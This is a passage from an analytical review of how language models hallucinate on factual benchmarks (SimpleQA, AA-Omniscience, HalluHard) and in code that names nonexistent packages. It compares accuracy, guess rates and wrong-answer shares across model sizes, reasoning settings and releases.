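The researchers also graded numerical answers more leniently. A model answered 8,333 when asked how many UN Volunteers served in 2019. The reference answer is 8,282, so the old grader marked this wrong, but the new one accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Adding such ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4 without any change to the model or the questions.

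That score is SimpleQA's headline measure, the F-score, which is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted answers that are correct. For C correct answers and T attempts on N questions, it simplifies to

F = 2C / (N + T).

One more attempt adds 1 to the denominator of F and, if the answer is right, 2 to the numerator. Guessing therefore raises F whenever the chance of being right is above F/2. A model with an F of 50 gains from any guess with more than a 25% chance of being right, so a developer who maximises F will still train a model to give many wrong answers. On SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4 scored 28.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.2, although Claude answered 16% of the questions wrong and Gemini 69%.

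### Scores from 2024 and 2025

OpenAI published the first group of results below with SimpleQA, and Google published the second with SimpleQA Verified. The guess rates are calculated from the other columns.

| Test and year | Model | Accuracy, A | Wrong-answer share, H | Abstained | Guess rate, g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 21% |
| | Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 36.9% | 39.6% | 48% |
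| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 51% |
| | GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% | 99% |
| | GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 98% |
| | o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 84% |
| SimpleQA Verified, 2025 | GPT-4o | 34.4% | 62.6% | 3.0% | 95% |
| | DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | 32.7% | 63.7% | 3.6% | 95% |
| | Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 20% |
| | GPT-5 mini | 17.3% | 23.1% | 59.6% | 28% |
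| | GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% | 89% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 98% |

The two groups are only roughly comparable. GPT-4o does worse on the newer set, which is expected because it was used to help select the questions. With 1,000 questions, sampling error alone is about 3 points either way.

The best accuracy in the table rose by about 13 points between the two years, but the leading model's share of wrong answers fell by only 4.5 points because Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never abstained. Progress was also uneven. GPT-4.5, which does not reason before answering, scored 62.5% on SimpleQA in February 2025, while GPT-5, a reasoning model released six months later, scored about 12 points lower on the newer set.

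Four families in these results include a small and a large model from the same generation. The developers don't publish the sizes, but they sell the first model in each row as a smaller version of the second.

| Small → large | Accuracy, A | Guess rate, g | Wrong-answer share, H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku → Claude 3 Opus | 5% → 24% | 21% → 48% | 20% → 37% |
| GPT-5 mini → GPT-5 | 17% → 51% | 28% → 89% | 23% → 44% |
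| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite → Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10% → 55% | 82% → 98% | 74% → 44% |
| GPT-4o mini → GPT-4o | 9% → 38% | 99% → 98% | 91% → 61% |

In every family, the larger model answered many more questions correctly, but it gave fewer wrong answers only where the small model guessed nearly all the time. In the Claude 3 and GPT-5 families, the small models abstained on most questions, and the larger ones gave almost twice as many wrong answers. This fits OpenAI's suggestion that abstaining at the right times is harder for a model with some knowledge of a subject. But the developers may also have trained the two sizes differently, and guessing doesn't always rise with size. GPT-5 nano, the smallest in its family, has a guess rate of 36%, higher than GPT-5 mini's.

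### What can inflate the trend

OpenAI released SimpleQA's questions and answers, so later models may have been trained on them. A model that has memorised the answers would score higher without knowing more about other rare facts.

Artificial Analysis publishes only some of the AA-Omniscience questions, so scores on the public and private questions can be compared to check for contamination. Across 86 models, net scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones. Models that had memorised the public answers should have scored higher on those questions, so contamination is probably not a large problem for AA-Omniscience. SimpleQA has no private questions, so it cannot be checked this way.

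Leaving search on has a much larger effect. With tools, models score almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified. If a model knows half the answers and looks up a fifth of the questions, its accuracy will be about 60% instead of 50%. A score is therefore evidence about stored facts only if the developer states that the model had no tools.

Changing the grader can also change the scores. AA-Omniscience was first graded by Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *Launching v4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that GPT-5.6 Luna was replacing a later Gemini model as the grader. Most models' scores on the company's Intelligence Index changed by less than a point, but that index averages many tests, so the effect on AA-Omniscience alone could have been larger.

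Grok 4's accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose from 39% at the benchmark's launch to 41% a few months later, and GPT-5's rose by a similar amount. A new grader or an update to the models could explain the increases.

How a benchmark grades hedged answers affects H. For example, one AA-Omniscience question asks who devised the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. If a model replies that it doesn't know but it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, the grading instructions count this as not attempted. Under SimpleQA's original rules, naming a wrong candidate counts as a wrong answer even if the model hedges.

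### How AA-Omniscience works

Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that matter to people's work, unlike the trivia in older tests. They built a program around GPT-5 that takes facts from authoritative sources, turns them into questions and filters out any that are ambiguous, repetitive or too easy. For example, the program rejected a question about when the documentation for Python 3.13 was last modified. It rewrote another so that people could answer it without having seen a particular manual. The original version of the test had 6,000 questions, including one about which county contained a farm in a 1963 Arkansas court case.

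GPT-5 wrote the questions, so their style may suit OpenAI's models, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. They tested candidate questions on models from several developers to make sure the final set was hard.

Models answer AA-Omniscience questions without tools. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models gave more correct answers than wrong ones and so had a positive net score (A − H). A model that always abstained would have scored zero and ranked fourth.

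| Model at launch | Accuracy, A | Guess rate, g | Wrong-answer share, H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 48% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 26% | 22% |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 were equally accurate, but GPT-5 gave ten more wrong answers per 100 questions. Compared with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 gave more than twice as many correct answers and more than twice as many wrong ones.

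### Accuracy follows size, but guessing does not

Among models with published sizes, Jackson and colleagues found that larger ones were clearly more accurate but did not consistently have lower guess rates. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters had a guess rate of 51% and a better net score than the larger Kimi K2 models. Nvidia's 9-billion-parameter Nemotron Nano had a better net score than some models of similar or larger size.

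In an early 2026 version of the leaderboard kept by Jackson and colleagues, accuracy rises with model size within the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families. Gemma 3 scored 4% with 1 billion parameters, 8% with 4 billion and 12% with 27 billion. Llama 3.1 scored 8% with 8 billion and 19% with 70 billion. These are gains of about 6 and 12 points per tenfold increase in size, below the average of 16 points that Li measured on other questions.

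The most accurate models at launch may also have led because of their size. In their launch article, Jackson and colleagues cite Elon Musk's statement that Grok 4 has 3 trillion parameters. On the early 2026 leaderboard, Grok 4 reached 41% accuracy, compared with 34% for Kimi K2.5, which has 1 trillion parameters. Comparing two models from different companies provides only weak evidence, though, because much else about their training differs.

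Small models often have the lowest guess rates. On a leaderboard from autumn 2026, Jackson and colleagues list MiniCPM5-1B, whose name suggests about a billion parameters, with a guess rate of 1%. Other models of about that size answered 4–7% of the questions correctly in early 2026, so MiniCPM5-1B probably abstains on more than 90% of them.

The early 2026 leaderboard lists a guess rate of 0% for Claude Opus 4.1, although the rate was 48% at launch. The page gives no accuracy for that model, so the zero may stand for missing data.

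### DeepSeek-R1 and other models with reasoning

DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 from the same base model as its ordinary assistant V3. On the early 2026 leaderboard, the original V3 answers 25.4% of questions correctly and R1 answers 30.7%. This 5-point gain is close to the one Yao and colleagues measured on SimpleQA. But an updated V3 from March 2025 scores only 22.2%, so changes other than reasoning training can move accuracy by several points.

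The same leaderboard lists many models both with and without reasoning:

| Model | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.5% | 25.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 40.7% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.1% | 37.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.5% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.2% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 22.9% | 34.3% |

The first two models, both from the first half of 2025, gained nothing from reasoning, while the later ones gained 5 to 11 points. Developers may have become better at training models to recall facts through reasoning. But reasoning can also raise accuracy by making a model less likely to abstain, as it did for DeepSeek V4 Pro in Li's tests, so accuracy alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

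GPT-5's accuracy rose from 28% at minimal reasoning effort to 37% at low effort, then only to 39% at medium and 41% at high. This matches the earlier finding that some reasoning helps recall much more than further reasoning does. GPT-5.2 is a partial exception, since it gained another 6 points between medium effort and its highest setting.

### Two steps in the Gemini series

Comparing Google's releases between 2025 and early 2026 nearly makes it possible to distinguish a change in knowledge from a change in guessing. Accuracy rose from 39% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 56% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the newer model's error rate was 35% lower on FACTS Parametric, Google's own closed-book test.

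Gemini 3 Pro usually guessed when it did not know the answer. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports an initial net score of 13 and an accuracy 14 points above Grok 4's, or about 53%. Subtracting the net score from accuracy gives a wrong-answer share of about 40%, which implies a guess rate of 85–90%. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reports a guess rate of 91% for the smaller Gemini 3 Flash.

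With Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy stayed at 55%, but the net score doubled from 16 to 33. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* puts the fall in the guess rate at 38 percentage points. Per 100 questions, the new model gave about 18 fewer wrong answers and less than one fewer correct answer. The model had learned to abstain on many questions it would have got wrong, at almost no cost in accuracy. (It might also have learned some new facts that made up for a few correct answers lost to caution.)

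The next table compares these two models with some of Anthropic's. All results come from the first version of AA-Omniscience, although the grader changed during this period. H and g are calculated from accuracy and the net score, except for Claude Opus 4.1, whose guess rate Jackson and colleagues published.

| Leaderboard date | Model | Accuracy, A | Wrong-answer share, H | Guess rate, g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
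| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 31% | 48% |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 32% | 60% |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 40% | 90% |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 50% |
| Autumn 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 73% |

Anthropic's models had the lowest guess rates at launch, but their guess rates rose as their accuracy did. From Claude Opus 4.1 to Claude Fable 5.1, the share of questions not answered correctly nearly halved while g rose by a factor of 1.5, so H still fell from 31% to 24%. Fable 5.1 was 12 points more accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro but gave slightly more wrong answers.

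A guess rate of 73% seems to conflict with Li's result of only 25% for Claude Fable 5 on the rarest facts. The two results come from different versions of the model and different questions. A model may easily recognise that it has never encountered an obscure hill or a little-cited researcher. The questions that a strong model misses on AA-Omniscience are more likely to concern familiar subjects, where it can get a detail wrong without detecting the error.

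Reasoning models can have low guess rates too. In spring 2026, the reasoning version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest guess rate that Artificial Analysis listed, at 17%. GPT-5.5 led on accuracy at the time, with 57%.

### Gemini 4 and its guess rate of 4%

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, which has 3,000 questions, half the original number, according to the company's methodology page. The company removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower than before, but Claude Fable 5.1's net score rose from 43 to 46. A difference between a model's scores on the two versions is therefore not evidence that the model improved or declined.

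The 4% guess rate belongs to Gemini 4 Argon at its high reasoning setting. Gemini 4 Carbon, at the same setting, has a guess rate of 11% and the highest net score of any model, 54. Carbon's accuracy follows from these two figures:

A − 0.11 × (1 − A) = 0.54, so A = 0.65 / 1.11 = 59%.

Its wrong-answer share is then 0.11 × 0.41, or about 5%.

Only an upper limit can be calculated for Argon's accuracy. Its net score is not among the top three, so that score is at most 46 and its accuracy is at most about 49%.

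| Version 1.1 | Accuracy, A | Wrong-answer share, H | Guess rate, g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | at most 49% | 2–4% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59% | 5% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 22% | 69% |

Carbon gives about 9 fewer correct answers and 17 fewer wrong ones than Fable 5.1 per 100 questions. Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good. Argon gives at least 10 fewer correct answers than Carbon but only two or three fewer wrong ones. Argon's lower guess rate is worth that loss only if a wrong answer does at least three or four times as much harm as a correct one does good.

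At such low levels, errors in the test matter. If about 3% of AA-Omniscience's questions were faulty, as Wei and colleagues estimated for SimpleQA, more than half of Carbon's wrong answers could be disagreements with a faulty reference answer.

The guess rate also becomes less reliable as accuracy rises. If Fable 5.1 correctly answered one more question in 100 instead of abstaining, its wrong answers would stay at 22, but the number of questions without a correct answer would fall from 32 to 31, so its guess rate would rise from 69% to 71%. The Intelligence Index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the guess rate a weight of 5%. The extra correct answer would therefore add 0.10 points for accuracy, but the higher guess rate would subtract 0.11, so the model's overall score would fall slightly.

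It is still unclear whether Gemini 4 gives fewer correct answers because of its caution. Carbon gives neither a correct nor a wrong answer to about 37% of the questions, mostly because it abstains, compared with about 10% for Fable 5.1. If Carbon could answer a quarter of those 37% correctly when forced to try, it would match Fable's accuracy, and caution alone would explain the gap. The experiments with small models suggest that some loss of accuracy is likely, since penalising wrong answers in training lowered it by 1 to 4 points. But Gemini 3.1 Pro cut its guess rate by about 40 points with hardly any loss.

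The scores don't show how Google lowered the guess rate. A training reward that penalises wrong answers could lower the rate, as could training on examples of abstaining or having the model check its answer before replying. Telling Carbon to answer every question would at least show how many correct answers it now withholds.

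## Long answers and questions about things that do not exist

In long answers, larger models get a smaller share of their claims wrong than smaller models, but their error rate rises more from the start of an answer to its end. Larger models are also better at recognising requests that are impossible in principle. They are much worse at recognising invented names that sound real. In one test, the largest coding models wrote code for 85% of the nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages users asked for.

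A biography has no fixed list of questions, so nobody can calculate accuracy (A) or the guess rate (g) for it. Researchers instead split the text into claims and report the share that are wrong, which is closest to the error rate among attempts. A model can lower this share by leaving out what it doesn't know.

### From the first claim to the last

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues that bigger language models are less reliable. Chakrabarti had eleven open models write biographies and other long answers with thinking off. The models came from the Qwen3, OLMo and Llama families and had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. A Claude model then extracted the claims and searched the web for support for each one.

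Chakrabarti fitted this formula to the results:

log-odds that a claim is wrong = a + b × position + u.

Position runs from 0 at the start of a response to 1 at its end, and u allows for some responses being harder than others. If p(0) and p(1) are the fitted error rates at the start and end, the "degradation" is (p(1) − p(0)) / p(0). These are the results for biographies by the Qwen3 models, with the end rates and the increases in points calculated from the other figures:

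| Parameters | Wrong at start | Degradation | Wrong at end | Increase in points | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 97% | 2% | 99% | 2 | 91% |
| 1.7 billion | 90% | 6% | 95% | 5 | 87% |
| 4 billion | 67% | 39% | 92% | 26 | 72% |
| 8 billion | 42% | 63% | 69% | 27 | 53% |
| 14 billion | 16% | 127% | 36% | 20 | 33% |
| 32 billion | 14% | 230% | 45% | 32 | 35% |

(The start and end rates describe a typical biography, while the last column averages over all of them, so it can fall outside their range.)

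Chakrabarti's two headline figures come from this table. The initial error rate falls by a factor of 7, from 97% to 14%. Degradation grows by a factor of 39, from 5.8% to 229.6%, excluding the smallest model, whose degradation was not statistically significant.

Total errors mostly fell, though. The share of wrong claims dropped from 91% to 35%, with a slight rise between the two largest models. The largest model wrote more claims per biography than the smallest (about 8 compared with 4.5), but fewer of them were wrong (just under 3 compared with about 4).

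The factor of 39 is also misleading, because a small model has almost no room to get worse. If 90% of its claims are wrong at the start, degradation can't exceed 11% even if every claim at the end is wrong. The increase from the start to the end of the response grew about sixfold, from 5 to 32 percentage points. The coefficient b, which doesn't have this ceiling, only doubled, from 0.82 to 1.65. For biographies by the Llama and OLMo models, b was lower in the largest model than in the smallest.

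On a second set of prompts, covering many topics, b rose with size in all three families, by factors of about 1.7 to 2.9. So larger models probably decline faster, but by far less than a factor of 39. They also start out much more accurate. Even at the end of a response, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters got 28% of its claims wrong on these prompts, while the smallest Qwen3 model got 63% wrong at the start.

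Chakrabarti's argument is strongest for a third set, 48 subjects from real conversations with chatbots, half of which have no Wikipedia page. From the smallest to the largest Qwen3 model, the error rate fell from 89% to 45% at the start of answers, but only from 92% to 85% at the end. These rates are probably too high, because the checker counted a claim as wrong if it wasn't in about ten saved web pages, which would often leave out true but obscure details.

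### Do early mistakes cause later ones?

Chakrabarti's explanation is that each false claim makes later false claims more likely, as an early guess can in a chain of thought. In responses with both right and wrong claims, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model got 80% of claims wrong after a wrong claim and 74% after a right one. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 50% and 29%. The larger model made fewer mistakes in both cases, but its error rate rose more after a wrong claim.

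The order of the facts could produce much the same pattern. A biography usually starts with the best-known facts and moves on to obscure ones. A small model gets nearly all of them wrong, so its error rate stays flat, while a larger model's error rate rises because it gets the well-known facts right and the obscure ones wrong. Chakrabarti's formula allows for some subjects being harder than others, but not for facts becoming harder within a response.

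An experiment provides some evidence for snowballing. A program compared each model's word probabilities with those of a larger model from the same family. Where the two differed sharply, the program made words with unusual levels of disagreement less likely, while keeping the average disagreement constant. The share of wrong claims in the rest of the response fell by 35–74% in six models. Later errors therefore depend partly on which words a model happens to produce. But the larger model's probabilities influenced those words, so some of the improvement may come from its greater knowledge.

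Snowballing would also make abstention harder. One way to detect hallucinations is to sample several continuations and measure how much their meaning varies. This variation was 28–34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim. A model that abstained whenever its answers varied would therefore catch more first mistakes than later ones.

### When every claim needs a source

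Chakrabarti tested small models that did not use reasoning. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested open models and leading commercial ones, many with thinking on. The benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another model, acting as the user, generates two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns.

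Outside programming, the tested model has to cite a source for every factual claim. A judging program looks for the source, reads the full text if it can, and marks the claim as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. For example, one model cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that SimpleQA includes time-sensitive questions. The paper is real, but it requires every question to have an answer that doesn't change over time.

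A true statement with the wrong source also counts as a hallucination, so the rates below are higher than the share of false statements. The judge agreed with human annotators on 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, while two humans agreed with each other on 92.5%.

Larger models hallucinated less in both families with several sizes. Without search, the average hallucination rate was 85% for GPT-5 nano and 72% for GPT-5, and 80% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60% for Claude Opus 4.5. Thinking lowered the rate from 72% to 65% for GPT-5 and from 59% to 54% for GPT-5.2, but barely changed it for DeepSeek V3.2 (76% without thinking, 77% with it).

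More reasoning reduced hallucination unevenly, much as it did on short questions. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46% with no reasoning, 29% at low effort, 34% at medium and 26% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 45% and 46% from low to high effort. Both models cited more sources at higher effort, which gave them more chances to make a mistake.

Web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average rate, from 60% to 30%, and lowered that of GPT-5.2 with thinking from 54% to 38%. That is still far from solving the problem, although GPT-5 with thinking and search answers 95% of SimpleQA questions correctly. The results for research questions show where search falls short:

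| Model | Source could not be confirmed | Source did not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 28% | 74% |
| The same with search | 6% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% | 84% |
| The same with search | 7% | 30% |

Search mostly stopped the models from inventing sources, but they still made many claims that the sources didn't support. One reason is that the models couldn't open PDFs from search results, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs.

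Even without search, the models got sources right far more often than content. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because many web pages repeat a paper's title but few repeat its detailed findings. If so, a famous paper's findings can be long-tail facts, just as a famous bridge's opening year can be.

Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation. Hallucination rates rose from turn to turn in the three areas that required citations. They fell in programming, probably because follow-up questions tended to be narrower, such as how to fix one function.

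### Obscure things and impossible ones

Fan and colleagues also asked short questions about artworks and research papers, some real but obscure and some invented. Models abstained more often on the invented ones. Slight familiarity again seems to make models less likely to abstain, since only the real titles could have appeared in the training text. GPT-5.2 abstained more with thinking than without, especially on obscure items, but DeepSeek's model showed the opposite trend.

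Nonexistent things can still be a hard case for models when the request is about programming. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 open models 270 requests that they designed to be impossible to satisfy. Some were for something that theory rules out, such as an exact count of the distinct items in a stream using a fixed amount of memory. Others were for code that uses an invented package (a package is ready-made software that programmers install by name).

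When a user asked for the invented JavaScript package dotenv-vault-lite, for example, DeepSeek V3.2 supplied an installation command, several options and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models hallucinated in response to that request. A model also counted as hallucinating if it warned that a package might not exist but wrote the code anyway.

| Model size | Theoretically impossible tasks | Plausible invented names | JavaScript and Rust packages only |
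|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion and over | 32% | 61% | 85% |

All four of the smallest models date from 2023 or 2024 and all five of the largest from 2025 or 2026, so part of the improvement may come from newer training methods rather than size. The researchers also ran the models in the first two groups in a compressed form, which may have made them worse.

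OpenAI's two gpt-oss models allow a cleaner comparison because they come from the same family and have similar training. The larger has over five times as many parameters, but both hallucinated on 46% of all requests. On impossible tasks, the larger model hallucinated slightly less often, at 26% compared with 30%. On invented names, the rates were practically equal, at 80% for the larger model and 79% for the smaller.

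Size probably helps more with impossible tasks than with package names, because impossible tasks follow general rules, as spelling does, while package names are arbitrary, like birthdays. The JavaScript registry, npm, has about 4.2 million packages, and most of them probably appear in few documents. A model that has never encountered a name therefore can't easily tell whether the package is obscure or doesn't exist.

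Models hallucinated on 14% of requests for misspelled versions of well-known packages, compared with 94% of requests for invented npm packages. Misspellings are easier because the model can recognise the real name behind them.

Models abstain on invented artworks because a question about an artwork usually asks for a fact they cannot infer, such as the artist's name. They write code for invented packages because a name like express-fastrouter indicates what the package should do, which is enough to write convincing code. The wording of a request may also make models less likely to doubt that a package exists. They hallucinated in response to 64% of requests for internal documentation and 43% of requests from someone learning the language.

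On 91 similar requests that could be fulfilled, the 17 models wrongly refused only once in 1,547 responses. They could probably have been much more cautious about invented names without refusing many reasonable requests.

In the study, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, hallucinated on 68% of the requests, compared with 37% for Qwen2.5-Coder, a model of the same size that does not reason. Qwen2.5-Coder also specialises in programming, so the study doesn't clearly show whether reasoning caused the difference.

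MiniMax-M3, another reasoning model, had by far the lowest rate on invented names among the large models, at 31%. But on 28 of 361 requests, including eight that were possible to fulfill, it reached the 16,384-token limit without answering. When Dasu and colleagues raised the limit to 131,072 tokens, it finished 23 of the 28.

### Packages that the model invents itself

Programmers usually describe a task and let the model choose the packages, which may not exist. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five models about 40,000 such prompts each and checked the package names in their answers against the live registries. The prompts came from a 2024 study by Spracklen and colleagues, so the results of the two studies can be compared over time.

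| Model | Nonexistent packages, share of package mentions |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in 2024 | 3.59% |
| Average commercial model in 2024 | 5.2% |
| Average open model in 2024 | 21.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.02% |

The best rate has not improved in two years. DeepSeek V3.2's rate is far below the 2024 average for open models, but it is also a much larger model than most open models people ran then. Size doesn't explain the order among the newer models, since Anthropic's smaller Haiku did better than Sonnet.

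The comparison may even make the newer models look better than they are. An earlier version of the study, which used a method closer to that of 2024, put their rates at 4.6–6.1%. The current version removes several kinds of false positive, such as correct import statements that use a different name for a package. The 2024 rates probably still include some of these, so the true rate for GPT-4 Turbo may be lower than 3.59%.

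Here too, the ranking depends on the denominator. GPT-5.4 mini has the highest rate of nonexistent packages per package mention but the lowest per response, at 2.15%. Its per-response rate is low mainly because it refused or returned no usable code for 32% of the prompts.

These rates are far below the 85% or more seen when a request names an invented package, because the model can choose familiar packages. The remaining errors are still a security risk. An attacker can register an invented name and fill the package with malware, and all five models had 104 invented names in common. Churilov found that someone had registered about 1% of the invented names within six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware.

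The study says little about reasoning, because the two Claude models ran without extended thinking and GPT-5.4 mini ran at minimal effort.

### Why the newest models rarely invent references

Invented references were once among the best-known hallucinations. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited were fake. Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026). Those models rarely invented references, though some other recent models still invent them.

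This was part of a Stanford project in which Queen and Zou used 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026 to repeat the tests behind 50 widely cited findings. They fitted a trend to each effect and called a finding "expired" if no more than a fifth of the original effect remained. The finding about invented references is one of the 22 that expired.

The result seems to conflict with HalluHard, where between 28% and 39% of claims about research had a source that the judge couldn't confirm when models answered without search. The models in HalluHard are older, which probably explains part of the difference. The tasks also differ, because a model writing a literature review can choose to cite famous works. HalluHard requires a source for each claim, and half of its research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations.

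The Stanford comparison is also about whether the cited works exist. HalluHard checks whether their content is reported accurately as well, and the models it tested failed that check far more often than the existence check. A literature review could therefore cite only real papers and still misreport many of them.

The newer models probably answered from memory, as GPT-3.5 did, because GPT-3.5 had no search in 2023 and Queen and Zou ran the same set-up on every model. If so, the newer models are better at recalling references or at leaving out doubtful ones. If they did use search, it could also explain part of the improvement, since it cut Claude Opus 4.5's unconfirmed sources from 39% to 7%.

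Queen and Zou also class invented package names and hallucinations in niche fields as "weakened", meaning that the effects are smaller than before but still present. This agrees with the studies of packages and obscure papers.

Their trends follow release dates, so they can't separate the effect of size from that of reasoning or other training. They also don't show whether newer models know more references or cite more cautiously. Smith and colleagues found that larger models could name more real works, especially on topics with a large literature, so greater knowledge is probably part of the explanation. Counting both the real and fake references in each review would help show how much caution also contributes.
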